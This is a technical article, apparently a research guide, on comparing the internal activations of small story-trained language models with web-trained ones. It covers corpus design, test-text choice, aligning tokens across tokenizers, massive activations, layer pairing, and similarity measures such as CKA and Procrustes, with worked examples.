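Eldan and Li required three random words in each story, whereas Finke and colleagues specified a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature. One sample prompt is for stories about responsibility that involve secret societies, in a lyric style and with inner monologue. In half the prompts, they also requested a grammatical feature, such as the progressive aspect, and in a third they asked GPT-4o-mini to write as a particular kind of person, such as a pedant, a jester or a child.

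The most effective change was probably to the openings. Language models tend to start stories in the same few ways, so many prompts specify the type of word a story starts with and its first letter, such as a noun beginning with "p". The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of stories. Some patterns still recur, such as characters who "felt a spark of" something and girls named Mia. The stories are also longer than those in TinyStories, averaging 225 words against 175, and slightly harder to read. A standard readability formula puts them at a US third-grade level, about half a grade higher than TinyStories.

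Each story comes with a record of the theme, topic, style and narrative feature in its prompt. A researcher can use these labels to check whether both models represent the difference between, say, stories about pirates and stories about school. The labels are imperfect. When GPT-4o-mini read 200 stories and tried to recover their labels, it got the topic right 49% of the time but the style only 14.5% of the time, though both results were better than chance.

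Finke and colleagues report that their models outperform TinyStories-33M with far fewer parameters, according to a GPT-based judge that graded 200 stories from each model. The better corpus may not be the only reason, because their models also have a newer design, called Llama, and their own tokenizer. To separate these factors, they trained a version of their largest model with GPT-2's tokenizer. The version with their own tokenizer scored 26.7 points higher out of 100 on coherence and 27.5 points higher on overall quality. They also trained a TinyStories model with the Llama design, which scored notably higher than the original on originality and coherence but still did worse than their best model.

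A large part of the advantage therefore comes from the tokenizer rather than the stories. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they never trained a TinyStories model with a tokenizer built for TinyStories, so nobody knows whether it would have gained as much. Tokenizer differences could also affect a comparison between a SimpleStories model and GPT-2, because the two use different tokenizers. The judge is also related to the model that wrote SimpleStories, so its scores may have favoured the models trained on those stories.

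### Why simple text makes small models fluent

If a story-trained model differs from a web-trained one, several properties of the stories could explain the difference. Stories like those in TinyStories use common words and short sentences, cover a narrow range of subjects and repeat many phrases. They were also written by a language model. Any of these properties could make the text easier for a small network to learn.

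Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that low variety in the training text's word sequences predicted fluency better than readability did. SimpleStories has more varied phrases than TinyStories, yet its models still write well, which complicates this finding slightly. The two results are compatible if both story corpora are far less varied than web text, or if SimpleStories' better tokenizer made up for the extra variety.

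Machine authorship deserves more attention as an explanation. When Finke and colleagues generated SimpleStories with GPT-4o-mini, they restricted the model at each step to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. The corpus therefore contains fewer surprising words than the model would otherwise have produced. Human writers have no such restriction, and this difference alone might make machine-written text easier for a small network to predict, whatever the subject or reading level.

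To test these explanations, a researcher could have a language model rewrite web pages in shorter sentences and more common words, then train one small model on the originals and another on the rewrites. The subject matter would stay roughly the same, so a difference in fluency could not come from the narrow subjects of children's stories. It could still come from machine authorship, so the experiment would need a third corpus, in which the same language model rewrites the pages without simplifying them. If the models trained on the two rewritten corpora were equally fluent, simple wording would not be the cause.

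### A matched comparison of two corpora

*Different Corpora, Different Skills* (Vaira, Chavales and Nugues, 2026) is the best recent example of a matched design. Neither of its corpora consists of synthetic stories or general web text, so its results provide little direct evidence about story-trained models. But its method shows what a careful comparison requires and where it can still go wrong.

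Vaira and colleagues trained models on the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and on the BabyLM 2026 corpus, a mixture of speech to children, other dialogue, simple Wikipedia articles and similar text. They took samples of 10 million and 37 million words from each corpus, then trained large models (360 million or 705 million parameters) and small models (58 million) on each sample. Some of the small models learned only from the text, while others also learned to imitate the predictions of two of the large models, a method called distillation. Corresponding models had the same architecture, training settings and tests, and the researchers trained every pair with two random seeds.

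They trained a separate tokenizer with 16,000 tokens on each sample, so the vocabularies differed although the procedure was the same. This was a reasonable choice for comparing test scores, but it would make the activations harder to compare. It also meant that samples with the same number of words had different numbers of tokens. The BabyLM samples had 1.37 times as many tokens as the *Britannica* samples, partly because their documents are very short and each needs markers at the start and end. The median document has five words in BabyLM and 318 in *Britannica*.

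The main tests were BLiMP and Entity Tracking. BLiMP presents pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable English, and tests whether the model gives that one the higher probability. In Entity Tracking, the model reads a series of operations, such as moving objects between boxes, and has to identify which of several continuations gives the correct final state. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the BabyLM model's score minus the *Britannica* model's for five of the ten kinds of model, so a positive number means the BabyLM model scored higher.

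| Model and sample | BLiMP, first seed | BLiMP, second seed | Entity Tracking, first seed | Entity Tracking, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58M, text only, 10M words | +6.88 | +8.97 | −2.97 | +6.49 |
| 58M, distilled, 10M words | +7.07 | +8.19 | −22.27 | −17.00 |
| GPT-2 design, 705M, 37M words | +10.16 | +9.61 | −13.70 | +7.44 |
| 58M, text only, 37M words | +9.91 | +9.66 | −5.49 | −12.23 |
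| 58M, distilled, 37M words | +10.32 | +10.79 | −4.70 | −5.06 |

BabyLM won all 20 comparisons on BLiMP by similar margins. *Britannica* won 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking, but the margins varied widely. With the GPT-2 design and 37 million words, *Britannica* led by 13.7 points with one seed, and BabyLM led by 7.4 with the other. A study with a single seed could have reported either result. Resampling the test questions, which Vaira and colleagues also did for the distilled models, would not reveal these differences between seeds, because it measures only how much a score depends on the choice of questions.

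Even two seeds give only a rough idea of the variation. The researchers also drew the text samples just once, so the results could depend on which articles and conversations they contained. More runs would be practical at this scale, since a 58-million-parameter model takes less than an hour to train on 10 million words without distillation.

Another test, EWoK, measures basic knowledge of the world. The two corpora tied on it, but the 58-million-parameter models all scored between 49.8% and 51.2%, about what guessing between two options would give. The models were probably too weak for the test to detect any difference, so the tie does not show that the corpora teach world knowledge equally well.

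A training method may suit one corpus better than the other, even when both models are trained the same way. With 10 million words and the first seed, distillation raised the *Britannica* model's score on Entity Tracking by 11 points and lowered the BabyLM model's by 8, to below chance, which widened the gap between them from 3 points to 22. With 37 million words, distillation had almost no effect on Entity Tracking. Anyone who trains a matched pair should therefore try more than one training method before attributing a difference to the text.

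Vaira and colleagues also checked whether BabyLM's extra tokens explained its higher BLiMP scores by retraining four of the BabyLM models and stopping each after the same number of training steps as its *Britannica* counterpart. The BabyLM models still scored 5.5 to 7.5 points higher on BLiMP. The *Britannica* models still scored higher on Entity Tracking in three of the four comparisons, and slightly lower in the fourth. This check equalises the amount of text processed in training, but the BabyLM models still drew on a larger pool of distinct text.

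The researchers suggest that the encyclopedia helps with Entity Tracking because its long passages stay on one topic and keep referring back to the same things. This is plausible, since a model can learn little about keeping track of things from a five-word document. But the corpora also differ in vocabulary, formality and age, and two corpora are not enough to tell which difference matters. A comparison of TinyStories and web text would have the same problem, even if the two models were otherwise matched.

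A matched pair for studying activations could keep most of this design and change the tokenizer. The researcher would train a single tokenizer on equal amounts of stories and web text, so that both models split every test passage in the same way and neither corpus has an advantage. The two corpora should contain the same number of tokens after deduplication, and each model should go through its own corpus the same number of times. The web-trained model will still be worse at predicting its own kind of text, because web text is harder to predict. Training it for longer would narrow that gap but make the amounts of training unequal, so the researcher has to match either prediction quality or amount of training and report the difference in the other.

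## Choosing the test text and lining up the tokens

Activation alignment means finding a correspondence between two models' activations on the same text. It requires many pairs of activations, one from the story-trained model and one from the web-trained model, taken at the same point in the same passage. Running the models on different passages produces no such pairs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer TinyStories model run on TinyStories and on GPT-2 small run on OpenWebText. This is a sensible way to evaluate autoencoders, since each model processes the kind of text it was trained on, but it doesn't provide the pairs needed to align the two models.

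### Why the choice of text affects the result

The test text can have a large effect on a similarity score. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) compared several web-trained models on Winogrande, which consists of short everyday puzzles about what a word refers to, and on HumanEval, which consists of programming problems. The similarity scores on the two texts had an average rank correlation of only 0.34. By one measure, GPT-J's similarity to the other models was about typical on the puzzles but unusually low on the code, perhaps because the models' training data contained different amounts of code. The training data of a story-trained model and a web-trained model differ much more than the training data of two web-trained models.

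Some text also produces more agreement whichever models are compared. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, rotated the activations of many language models into a common space and measured how closely the models agreed on individual six-word sentences. The models agreed most on ordinary scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, and least on technical statements, sentence fragments and text that looked like search-engine spam. The best predictor of agreement was how probable the sentence was, with a correlation of 0.19 after accounting for word frequency and other properties. This correlation is weak, but children's stories consist largely of predictable everyday scenes, so a high agreement score on stories may be partly due to the text.

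### Stories, web pages and controlled sentences

Stories are the easiest test text to justify because both models can process them. They work well for trying out a method or looking for a shared mechanism, but they don't use most of what web training added. A feature for legal contracts stays inactive in a story about a lost kitten, for example, so the models may look alike only because the test text leaves out the subjects on which they differ.

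The duplicates in TinyStories are a problem for the test text too. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, split the corpus at random and found that 27% of the validation stories appeared word for word in the training portion. Researchers should also limit how many tokens they take from the formulaic openings, because too many would fill the test with nearly identical pairs.

Web pages cover subjects that the stories leave out, but they are unlike the text the story-trained model learned from. When that model processes a page about mortgage rates, its activations partly reflect what it learned from stories and partly how unfamiliar the input is. A low similarity score could mean that the web-trained model has learned something extra, or only that the story-trained model processes the page poorly.

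In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested how a story-trained model responds to unfamiliar input. They trained an eight-layer version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, with single characters as tokens, and a sparse autoencoder on each layer. When they added a typo to every word of the test stories, nearly 30% more features became active in layer 6 than on the clean text. Each character was its own token and the typos did not change the length of any word, so tokenization cannot explain the increase. But the autoencoders had trained only on clean stories, so some of the extra features may reflect the autoencoders' limits rather than the language model's. Either way, a researcher comparing features on such text could mistake a response to unfamiliar input for a response to the subject matter.

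Unfamiliar text can also make models look similar. Parra trained five copies of GPT-2 small on each of five corpora: TinyStories, Python, C, assembly code, and machine code written as hexadecimal text. Parra then ran all 25 models on the same English sentences and compared them using CKA (centered kernel alignment), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. From the fifth layer onwards, the average score between models trained on the same corpus was 0.90 for TinyStories and 0.86 for machine code, even though the machine-code models weren't trained on English. The machine-code models' activations varied along only about three directions, compared with up to 26 for the TinyStories models, and high similarity scores are easier to get when activations capture so little about the text.

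Parra's experiment is close in design to a comparison of story-trained and web-trained models, because its models share an architecture, a tokenizer and a test text. But none of them trained on web text, so the experiment's evidence is indirect. Parra also declines to attribute the differences among the code models to particular programming languages, because the models were reading English rather than code. The same caution applies to a story-trained model reading web pages.

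It is hard to predict whether unfamiliar input will raise or lower similarity. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of vision models, suggests that the gap between two kinds of model can narrow on images far from their training data, perhaps because both then rely on more general features.

A researcher with enough resources should use both stories and web pages, and report the results separately. Pooling them can inflate the similarity score, because models can look similar just by distinguishing stories from web pages. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) kept its texts separate when it compared 23 web-trained models on encyclopedia articles, two sets of maths problems and a set of questions that test truthfulness. The scores on encyclopedia articles and on one of the maths sets agreed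 relatively poorly.

A story-trained model and a web-trained model may be similar on stories but less so on web pages because they share what stories require and differ on the rest. Similarity might also drop because web pages are less predictable, which could affect even two web-trained models. To check this, the researcher can run a second web-trained model on both texts. If similarity between the two web-trained models falls just as far, the drop is no evidence of an effect of story training. If it falls less, the remaining difference still combines the story-trained model's missing knowledge with its unfamiliarity with web text, and the two texts alone cannot separate these effects.

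Controlled sentences avoid much of this problem. The researcher writes them using only words and constructions common in both corpora, and varies one property at a time. For example, "The dog near the girls was hungry" and "The dogs near the girl were hungry" could help test whether both models represent the number of the subject. Such sentences give the clearest evidence about a particular mechanism. However, they cannot show what web training added outside the shared vocabulary, and a few hundred sentences of similar form may be too repetitive for fitting a general correspondence between the models. The sentences in different conditions should also be about equally probable, given what Saha and colleagues found.

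### Checking how unfamiliar a text is

The most direct check is to measure each model's loss on the test text. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) shows a fair way to do this for models that share a tokenizer. It took a fixed slice of five million tokens from each of three web corpora, split each slice into windows of 513 tokens, and scored every model on the same windows, including some models trained only on synthetic text.

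If the tokenizers differ, losses per token are not comparable, because a tokenizer that produces smaller pieces spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens. The researcher can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead:

loss per character = −(1/*C*) · Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ)

Here *C* is the number of characters in the passage, and *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the passage's *i*-th token. If the story-trained model's loss is much higher on a web page than on unseen stories, while the web-trained model's loss rises far less, the page is probably unfamiliar to the story-trained model and not just difficult. Keeping only the pages that both models predict well selects for predictable text, on which models tend to agree anyway.

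Another check is the share of words in the test text that never occur in the story corpus. This is easy to calculate, but a low share doesn't guarantee that the corpus resembles the test text. Parra used models' activations to predict people's brain responses to sentences. For one set of sentences, TinyStories contained 99% of the distinct words and the Python corpus contained 98%, yet the Python models did little better on that set than untrained networks. Python files use words such as "string" in different contexts from ordinary English sentences. Counting how often each word occurs doesn't solve the problem either, because the average token in the sentences was more frequent in the assembly corpus than in TinyStories.

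Parra also replaced every content word in TinyStories with an invented word and trained new models on the result. The new models' activations predicted the brain responses about as well as those of models trained on the original stories, with average correlations of 0.115 and 0.107 respectively. Three seeds each are too few to establish that the two are equal, but the result suggests that familiar patterns of use matter as well as familiar words. It may therefore be better to check what share of the test text's two- or three-word sequences are missing from the story corpus than to check single words.

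The number of tokens per word also gives some indication, because tokenizers tend to split rare words into more pieces. The token count should exclude start and end markers for documents. With two markers per document, they account for about 0.23 of the 1.95 tokens per word that Vaira and colleagues report for BabyLM. This check is less useful for TinyStories-33M, because its tokenizer keeps some words whole that never occur in the stories.

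If a sparse autoencoder for the story-trained model already exists, the researcher can also use the "energy score" that Suresh and colleagues propose:

*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / *s* + Σ *z*ᵢ · log((1 − *p*ᵢ) / *p*ᵢ)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activation *x* as *x̂*, relative to its median error *s* on the training text. In the second term, *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *p*ᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. The score is high when the reconstruction is poor or when strongly active features are rare in stories.

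### Lining up tokens from different tokenizers

This step is necessary only when the tokenizers differ, as with a SimpleStories model and GPT-2. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, faced the same problem with larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their aligner works through both sequences of tokens together:

1. Skip tokens without content, such as spaces and special markers.
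2. Convert the next token of each model back into text. If the texts match, save both activations and move on.
3. If they differ, treat each token as the start of a window. Add a token to the window with the shorter text, and repeat until both windows contain the same text.
4. Save the activation at the last token of each window, then continue with the text that follows.
5. If the windows never match, stop and keep the pairs from the text before that point.

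The table shows this procedure for the sentence "Mia unwrapped the decorations," with two invented ways of splitting it into tokens. The aligner saves the activations of the tokens in bold.

| Matching text | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | **Mia** | **Mia** |
| unwrapped | un + **wrapped** | unw + **rapped** |
| the | **the** | **the** |
| decorations | decor + **ations** | **decorations** |
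| . | **.** | **.** |

At the second word, the aligner compares "un" from model A with "unw" from model B. Model A's window is shorter, so it grows to "unwrapped". Model B's window is now shorter, so it grows to "unwrapped" too, and the two match. Seven tokens from model A and six from model B produce five pairs.

The aligner saves the last token because these models process text from left to right. At "decor", model A has not yet received the rest of the word, but at "ations" it has received the same text as model B. The match is imperfect because model B starts from an embedding for the whole word, while model A starts from an embedding for a fragment and has to get the rest through attention. A researcher can check whether this difference matters by repeating the comparison on only the windows that contain one token in each model.

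*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the aligner to several models at once, which is useful if a comparison also includes, say, Pythia. The extended aligner keeps adding a token to the window with the shortest text until all the windows match, ignoring differences in capitalisation, spacing and character encoding. If a window grows beyond 16 tokens, the aligner skips the rest of that chunk of text.

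Both versions rarely fail on web text. Jiralerspong and Bricken fully aligned more than 99% of 1,000 samples for each of two pairs of models. Most of the failures were chat transcripts, often with emoji or unusual quotation marks. Ognev and colleagues fully aligned 11,495 of 11,504 chunks of educational web text across four models. 93% of the windows contained a single token in every model. Seven of the nine failures involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and the other two involved 17-digit identifiers.

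A SimpleStories model will probably have fewer single-token windows because its vocabulary has only 4,096 tokens. The two models in one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's pairs have vocabularies of roughly 150,000 and 200,000. The SimpleStories tokenizer will split many words on a web page into several pieces, so a researcher who keeps only single-token windows may be left mostly with short, common words. It therefore helps to report how much of the text remains after alignment and which kinds of words are lost.

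Both models also need the same preceding text. Since one tokenizer may split the same passage into more tokens than the other, researchers should cut long passages at the same word, not after the same number of tokens. Cutting the end of the preceding text instead of the beginning can do even more damage. In one of Parra's analyses, each step gave the models more of a story, but the program kept only the first 1,024 tokens. Once a story exceeded that limit, every later step had the same input. This affected 411 of 1,317 inputs, and Parra did not interpret the results.

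### Removing very large activations

Some pairs should be left out of the comparison. In the middle layers of many transformers, a few numbers are thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call these massive activations and define them roughly as numbers above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median size in the same layer. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

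Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates of the activation vector whatever the text, and at very few tokens. In GPT-2, they appear only at the first token of the input. In some other models, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, or at words such as "and". They typically emerge after the first few layers and fade in the last few. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces those at the first token to a particular layer, and mainly to its MLP.

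These numbers contain almost no information about the passage. LLaMA2-7B performed as well as before when Sun and colleagues fixed them at their average values, but its performance collapsed when just four of them were set to zero. The model apparently needs them as constants. However, they can dominate any measure that uses squared distances. If the other 4,095 numbers in a LLaMA2-7B activation were all about 0.2, their squares would add up to about 164, whereas the square of 2,622 is nearly 6.9 million.

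Small models can have massive activations too. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models with 160 million and 290 million parameters that had a separate channel for their predictions, a change that might have made massive activations unnecessary. The activations reappeared in the new channel, again at the first token and in fixed coordinates. Many story-trained models are smaller and have only a few layers, so a researcher should check each one instead of assuming it behaves like GPT-2.

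Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, reports that averages over all the tokens, including the first, had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 for practically any two words, even random pairs. Leaving out the first token fixed this.

Removing the first token may not be enough. It did not fix everything in a comparison of Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, where the middle layers of the trained models had a CKA of about 0.01, while those of untrained versions with random weights had a CKA of about 0.81. A measure that only considers which inputs are nearest neighbours scored the trained models higher, as expected, at 0.18 to 0.30, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes CKA's reversed order to a few very large coordinates. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and FLAN-T5,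 unlike the models here, processes text in both directions.

Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations from outlier features, which are coordinates with large values at many tokens. Removing tokens does not help with outlier features, so they need a separate check. To find massive activations, a researcher can compare the length of each activation vector with the median for that model and layer. Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any vector more than twice as long as the median, after finding that some of Qwen's were ten times as long, especially at the first token. If either model's vector is too long, the researcher has to remove the pair. A limit this strict might also remove unusual tokens that matter, so the researcher should look at what it excludes.

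The other check is to measure each coordinate's share of the total variance. If one or two coordinates account for most of it, the researcher should calculate the similarity with and without them. A large difference means the original score mostly reflected those coordinates.

### Single tokens or whole sentences

Comparing individual tokens preserves the most detail. A feature that responds only to a new character's name may be active on one token in a sentence, and averaging over the sentence would dilute it. Single tokens are therefore the better choice for matching features or attention-based mechanisms. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so 10,000 tokens from 50 stories provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent samples would.

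Sentence averages suit questions about topic or overall meaning, such as whether both models place stories about pirates close together. They don't need the aligner, because each average covers the whole sentence however the tokenizer splits it. But a plain average gives more weight to words that are split into more tokens. If "decorations" is two tokens in one model and one in the other, it counts twice in the first average and once in the second. Averaging over the aligner's matched windows gives each piece of text the same weight in both models.

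Parra instead used the activation at the last token of each sentence, with all the preceding text in context. This also gives one vector per sentence, but it may mostly reflect the model's prediction of the next token. If the last token is a full stop, it may also have a massive activation in some models.

### Pairing layers

When two models have different numbers of layers, the usual starting point for pairing them is relative depth. For layer *a* of a model with *n* layers, the corresponding layer of a model with *m* layers is approximately

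*b* = *a* · *m* / *n*

Layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 of TinyStories-33M would then correspond to layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of GPT-2 small.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) provides some support for this rule. It compared which texts each layer represents as most similar to a given text. In one example, layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B shared six of the ten nearest texts, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Layer 10 of Llama resembled layer 20 of Gemma, but Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so these layers are 31% and 48% of the way through and their depths match only approximately. All these models are also far deeper than a story-trained model, whose few layers may have to combine steps that GPT-2 spreads over several.

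The choice of depth also affects the score. When Ognev and colleagues reconstructed each model's activations from another's, they explained on average 60% of the variance about 85% of the way through the models, and 65% about halfway through. A researcher who reports only one pair of layers could therefore get a different result by choosing another pair.

These models are small enough to compare every layer of one with every layer of the other, which gives 48 scores for TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small. The highest score will be high partly by luck, so the researcher should choose the pair of layers using one set of passages and report its score on another. When the models have the same number of layers, Parra's simpler approach is to decide in advance to average the result over all of them.

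Some software returns the last layer's activations after a final normalisation step, which rescales them before the model makes its prediction. Parra's activations for the last layer include this step, but those for earlier layers do not. Comparing a normalised last layer with an unnormalised middle layer would partly measure the effect of that step, so the researcher should take both sets of activations before it.

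## Fitting one model's activations to the other's

Once the tokens and layers are matched, a researcher has two tables of activations, *X* from model A and *Y* from model B. Each table has *n* rows, one per piece of text in the same order, and one column per activation dimension. The researcher subtracts the average from every column, so that a constant offset between the models doesn't affect the result, and then measures how well the tables correspond.

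There are several ways to measure how well one model's activations fit the other's, and they can give very different results for the same two models. All of them are meant to ignore rotations, because individual coordinates in the residual stream have no special meaning. They differ mainly in how they treat stretching. An example with two models of width 2 and four inputs is small enough to work by hand.

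| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

On a graph, model A's points are the corners of a square, and model B's are the corners of a diamond twice as tall as it is wide. Rotating the square 90 degrees anticlockwise and then doubling its height produces the diamond.

### Methods that fit a map

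Linear regression looks for a table of weights *W* that turns model A's activations into model B's. Ridge regression also penalises large weights. It minimises

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + *λ*‖*W*‖²

where ‖*M*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *M*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*

The penalty mainly affects directions in which model A's activations barely vary. An ordinary regression may put huge weights on these directions and amplify noise. The score is the share of model B's variance that the map reproduces:

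*R*² = 1 − ‖*Y* − *XW*‖² / ‖*Y*‖²

Without the penalty, rotating, stretching or shearing model A's activations doesn't change the score, because *W* can undo it. Stretching model B's activations does change the score, because errors count most along the directions in which those activations vary most. In the example, the weights that send (1, 0) to (0, 2) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0) reproduce all four points, so *R*² is 1. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) call this kind of score linear predictivity and credit it to Yamins and colleagues, who in 2014 used neural networks to predict brain responses.

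A Procrustes fit allows only rotations and reflections. It looks for the matrix *Q* that minimises

‖*Y* − *XQ*‖², where *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

Peter Schönemann published a general solution in 1966, according to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures. It uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. If *X*ᵀ*Y* = *USV*ᵀ, then *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. The stretch factors *σ*₁, *σ*₂, … are the singular values, and the similarity score is

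(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …) / (‖*X*‖ · ‖*Y*‖)

Dividing by the sizes of the two tables makes the score independent of their overall scale. In the example, *X*ᵀ*Y* has the rows (0, 4) and (−2, 0), so its singular values are 4 and 2. The sizes are ‖*X*‖ = 2 and ‖*Y*‖ = √10, so the score is (4 + 2)/(2√10) ≈ 0.95. The best fit turns the square by 90 degrees and scales it by 1.5, leaving every corner 0.5 from its target.

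*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) adapted this idea to neural networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) points out that an advantage of the Procrustes distance is that it is a true metric, so the distance from model A to model C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This helps when a study compares several seeds of each model.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches both models at once. It finds a direction in each model such that the values along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the previous ones, and so on. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a step before this that keeps only enough directions in each model to explain 99% of its variance, because they found that many of the remaining directions were mostly noise.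 If *m*₁ and *m*₂ directions remain and the correlations are *ρ*₁, *ρ*₂, …, the score is

(*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + …) / min(*m*₁, *m*₂)

An invertible linear change to either model's activations doesn't alter the SVCCA score, provided the change doesn't affect which directions the extra step keeps. SVCCA gives the example a score of 1. The score is an average of correlations that gives every remaining direction the same weight, even if one explains half the variance and another a thousandth.

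### Methods that compare the inputs with each other

Another approach is to measure how similar the inputs are to each other within each model, and then compare the two patterns. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to the study of neural networks this way, building on earlier work from 2002 and 2012 on comparing similarity functions. Its linear version is

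CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Linear CKA equals the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products. Each table records how similar one model's activations are for every pair of inputs. Like the Procrustes score, linear CKA is unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall scale. In the example, ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² is 16 + 4 = 20, and the denominator is √8 · √68 = √544, so linear CKA is about 0.86.

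RSA comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in 2008. For every pair of inputs *i* and *j*, the researcher calculates a distance *d*(*i*, *j*) in each model, and then correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(*d*ᴬ(*i*, *j*), *d*ᴮ(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs with *i* < *j*

Wu and Khosla use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. Their distance is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. Rotating the activations can change this distance slightly, but it doesn't change the ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

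Nearest-neighbour overlap, which Huh and colleagues used to test their convergence hypothesis, considers only which inputs are closest. If *N*ᴬ(*i*) is the set of the *k* inputs nearest to input *i* in model A, and *N*ᴮ(*i*) is the same for model B, the score is the average over all inputs of

|*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that this leaves the distances themselves unconstrained. The score also depends on *k*. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that it rises to 1 as *k* approaches the number of inputs, because every other input then counts as a neighbour.

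### Why the scores differ

| Method | Changes it ignores, besides rotation | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Regression from A to B, no penalty | Any invertible linear change to A | 1 |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear change to either model, if the same directions remain | 1 |
| Procrustes | Overall scale | 0.95 |
| Linear CKA | Overall scale | 0.86 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | Any change that leaves each input with the same two neighbours | 0.75 |
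| RSA with ranked distances | Any change that keeps the distances in the same order | 0 |

The two models' points differ only in shape. Model A's points spread equally in both directions, while model B's spread twice as far in one direction as in the other. Regression and SVCCA can rescale each direction separately, so this difference doesn't affect their scores. After the quarter-turn, the Procrustes score is the cosine similarity between the spreads (1, 1) and (2, 1), which is 0.95. CKA compares variances, which are squared spreads, so its score is the cosine similarity between (1, 1) and (4, 1). This is lower, at 0.86, because squaring makes the difference in shape look larger.

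RSA and neighbour overlap depend on the distances between inputs, which the stretch changes. Inputs 2 and 4 are at opposite corners of the square, but they are the closest pair in the diamond. Inputs 1 and 3 are the farthest apart in both. These two effects cancel exactly when the distances are ranked, so the rank correlation is 0, whereas a correlation of the distances themselves would be 0.53. Real data has millions of pairs, so a single stretch is unlikely to change RSA this much.

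CKA can also be higher than the Procrustes score. Suppose two models share one direction with a spread of 10, and each has 20 other directions with a spread of 1 that are unrelated to the other model's. The Procrustes score is 100/120, or 0.83, while CKA is 10,000/10,020, or 0.998. Massive activations and outlier features can inflate CKA in the same way.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should ignore stretching. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because networks trained from different random parameters develop similar large directions, which suggests that a direction's relative size carries information. A score that ignores size doesn't distinguish models that agree only on their largest directions from models that agree only on their smallest. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, object that appending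 1,000 random numbers to every activation would lower CKA, even though the network could ignore them. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different purposes. Regression is better for testing whether GPT-2 contains the information that a story-trained model uses, while Procrustes or CKA is better for testing whether the same distinctions are equally prominent in both models.

The best-known evidence for CKA comes from image networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical networks from different random parameters and checked how often each method matched a layer to the same layer of another network. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the better of two SVCCA scores 15.1%. But when they repeated the test on transformers, every method did reasonably well and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA, so the case for CKA is weaker for language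 models. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, also report that their method matches layers better than both CKA and SVCCA. They build a dictionary of selected activations for each model and compare which pieces of text the activations came from.

The choice of method also affects whether models appear to converge. In one of Huh and colleagues' main comparisons, the highest neighbour overlap was 0.16, and they left open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, chance would give about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance but far below 1, the score for identical neighbours. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, the finding that more capable models are more similar holds only for neighbour overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*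 (2026) found that the trend weakens under measures that require closer agreement on distances, both among near neighbours and across the whole set. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the trend also weakens with a larger set of items. Researchers testing story-trained and web-trained models for convergence should therefore report at least one measure that takes distances into account.

### Testing the map on new text

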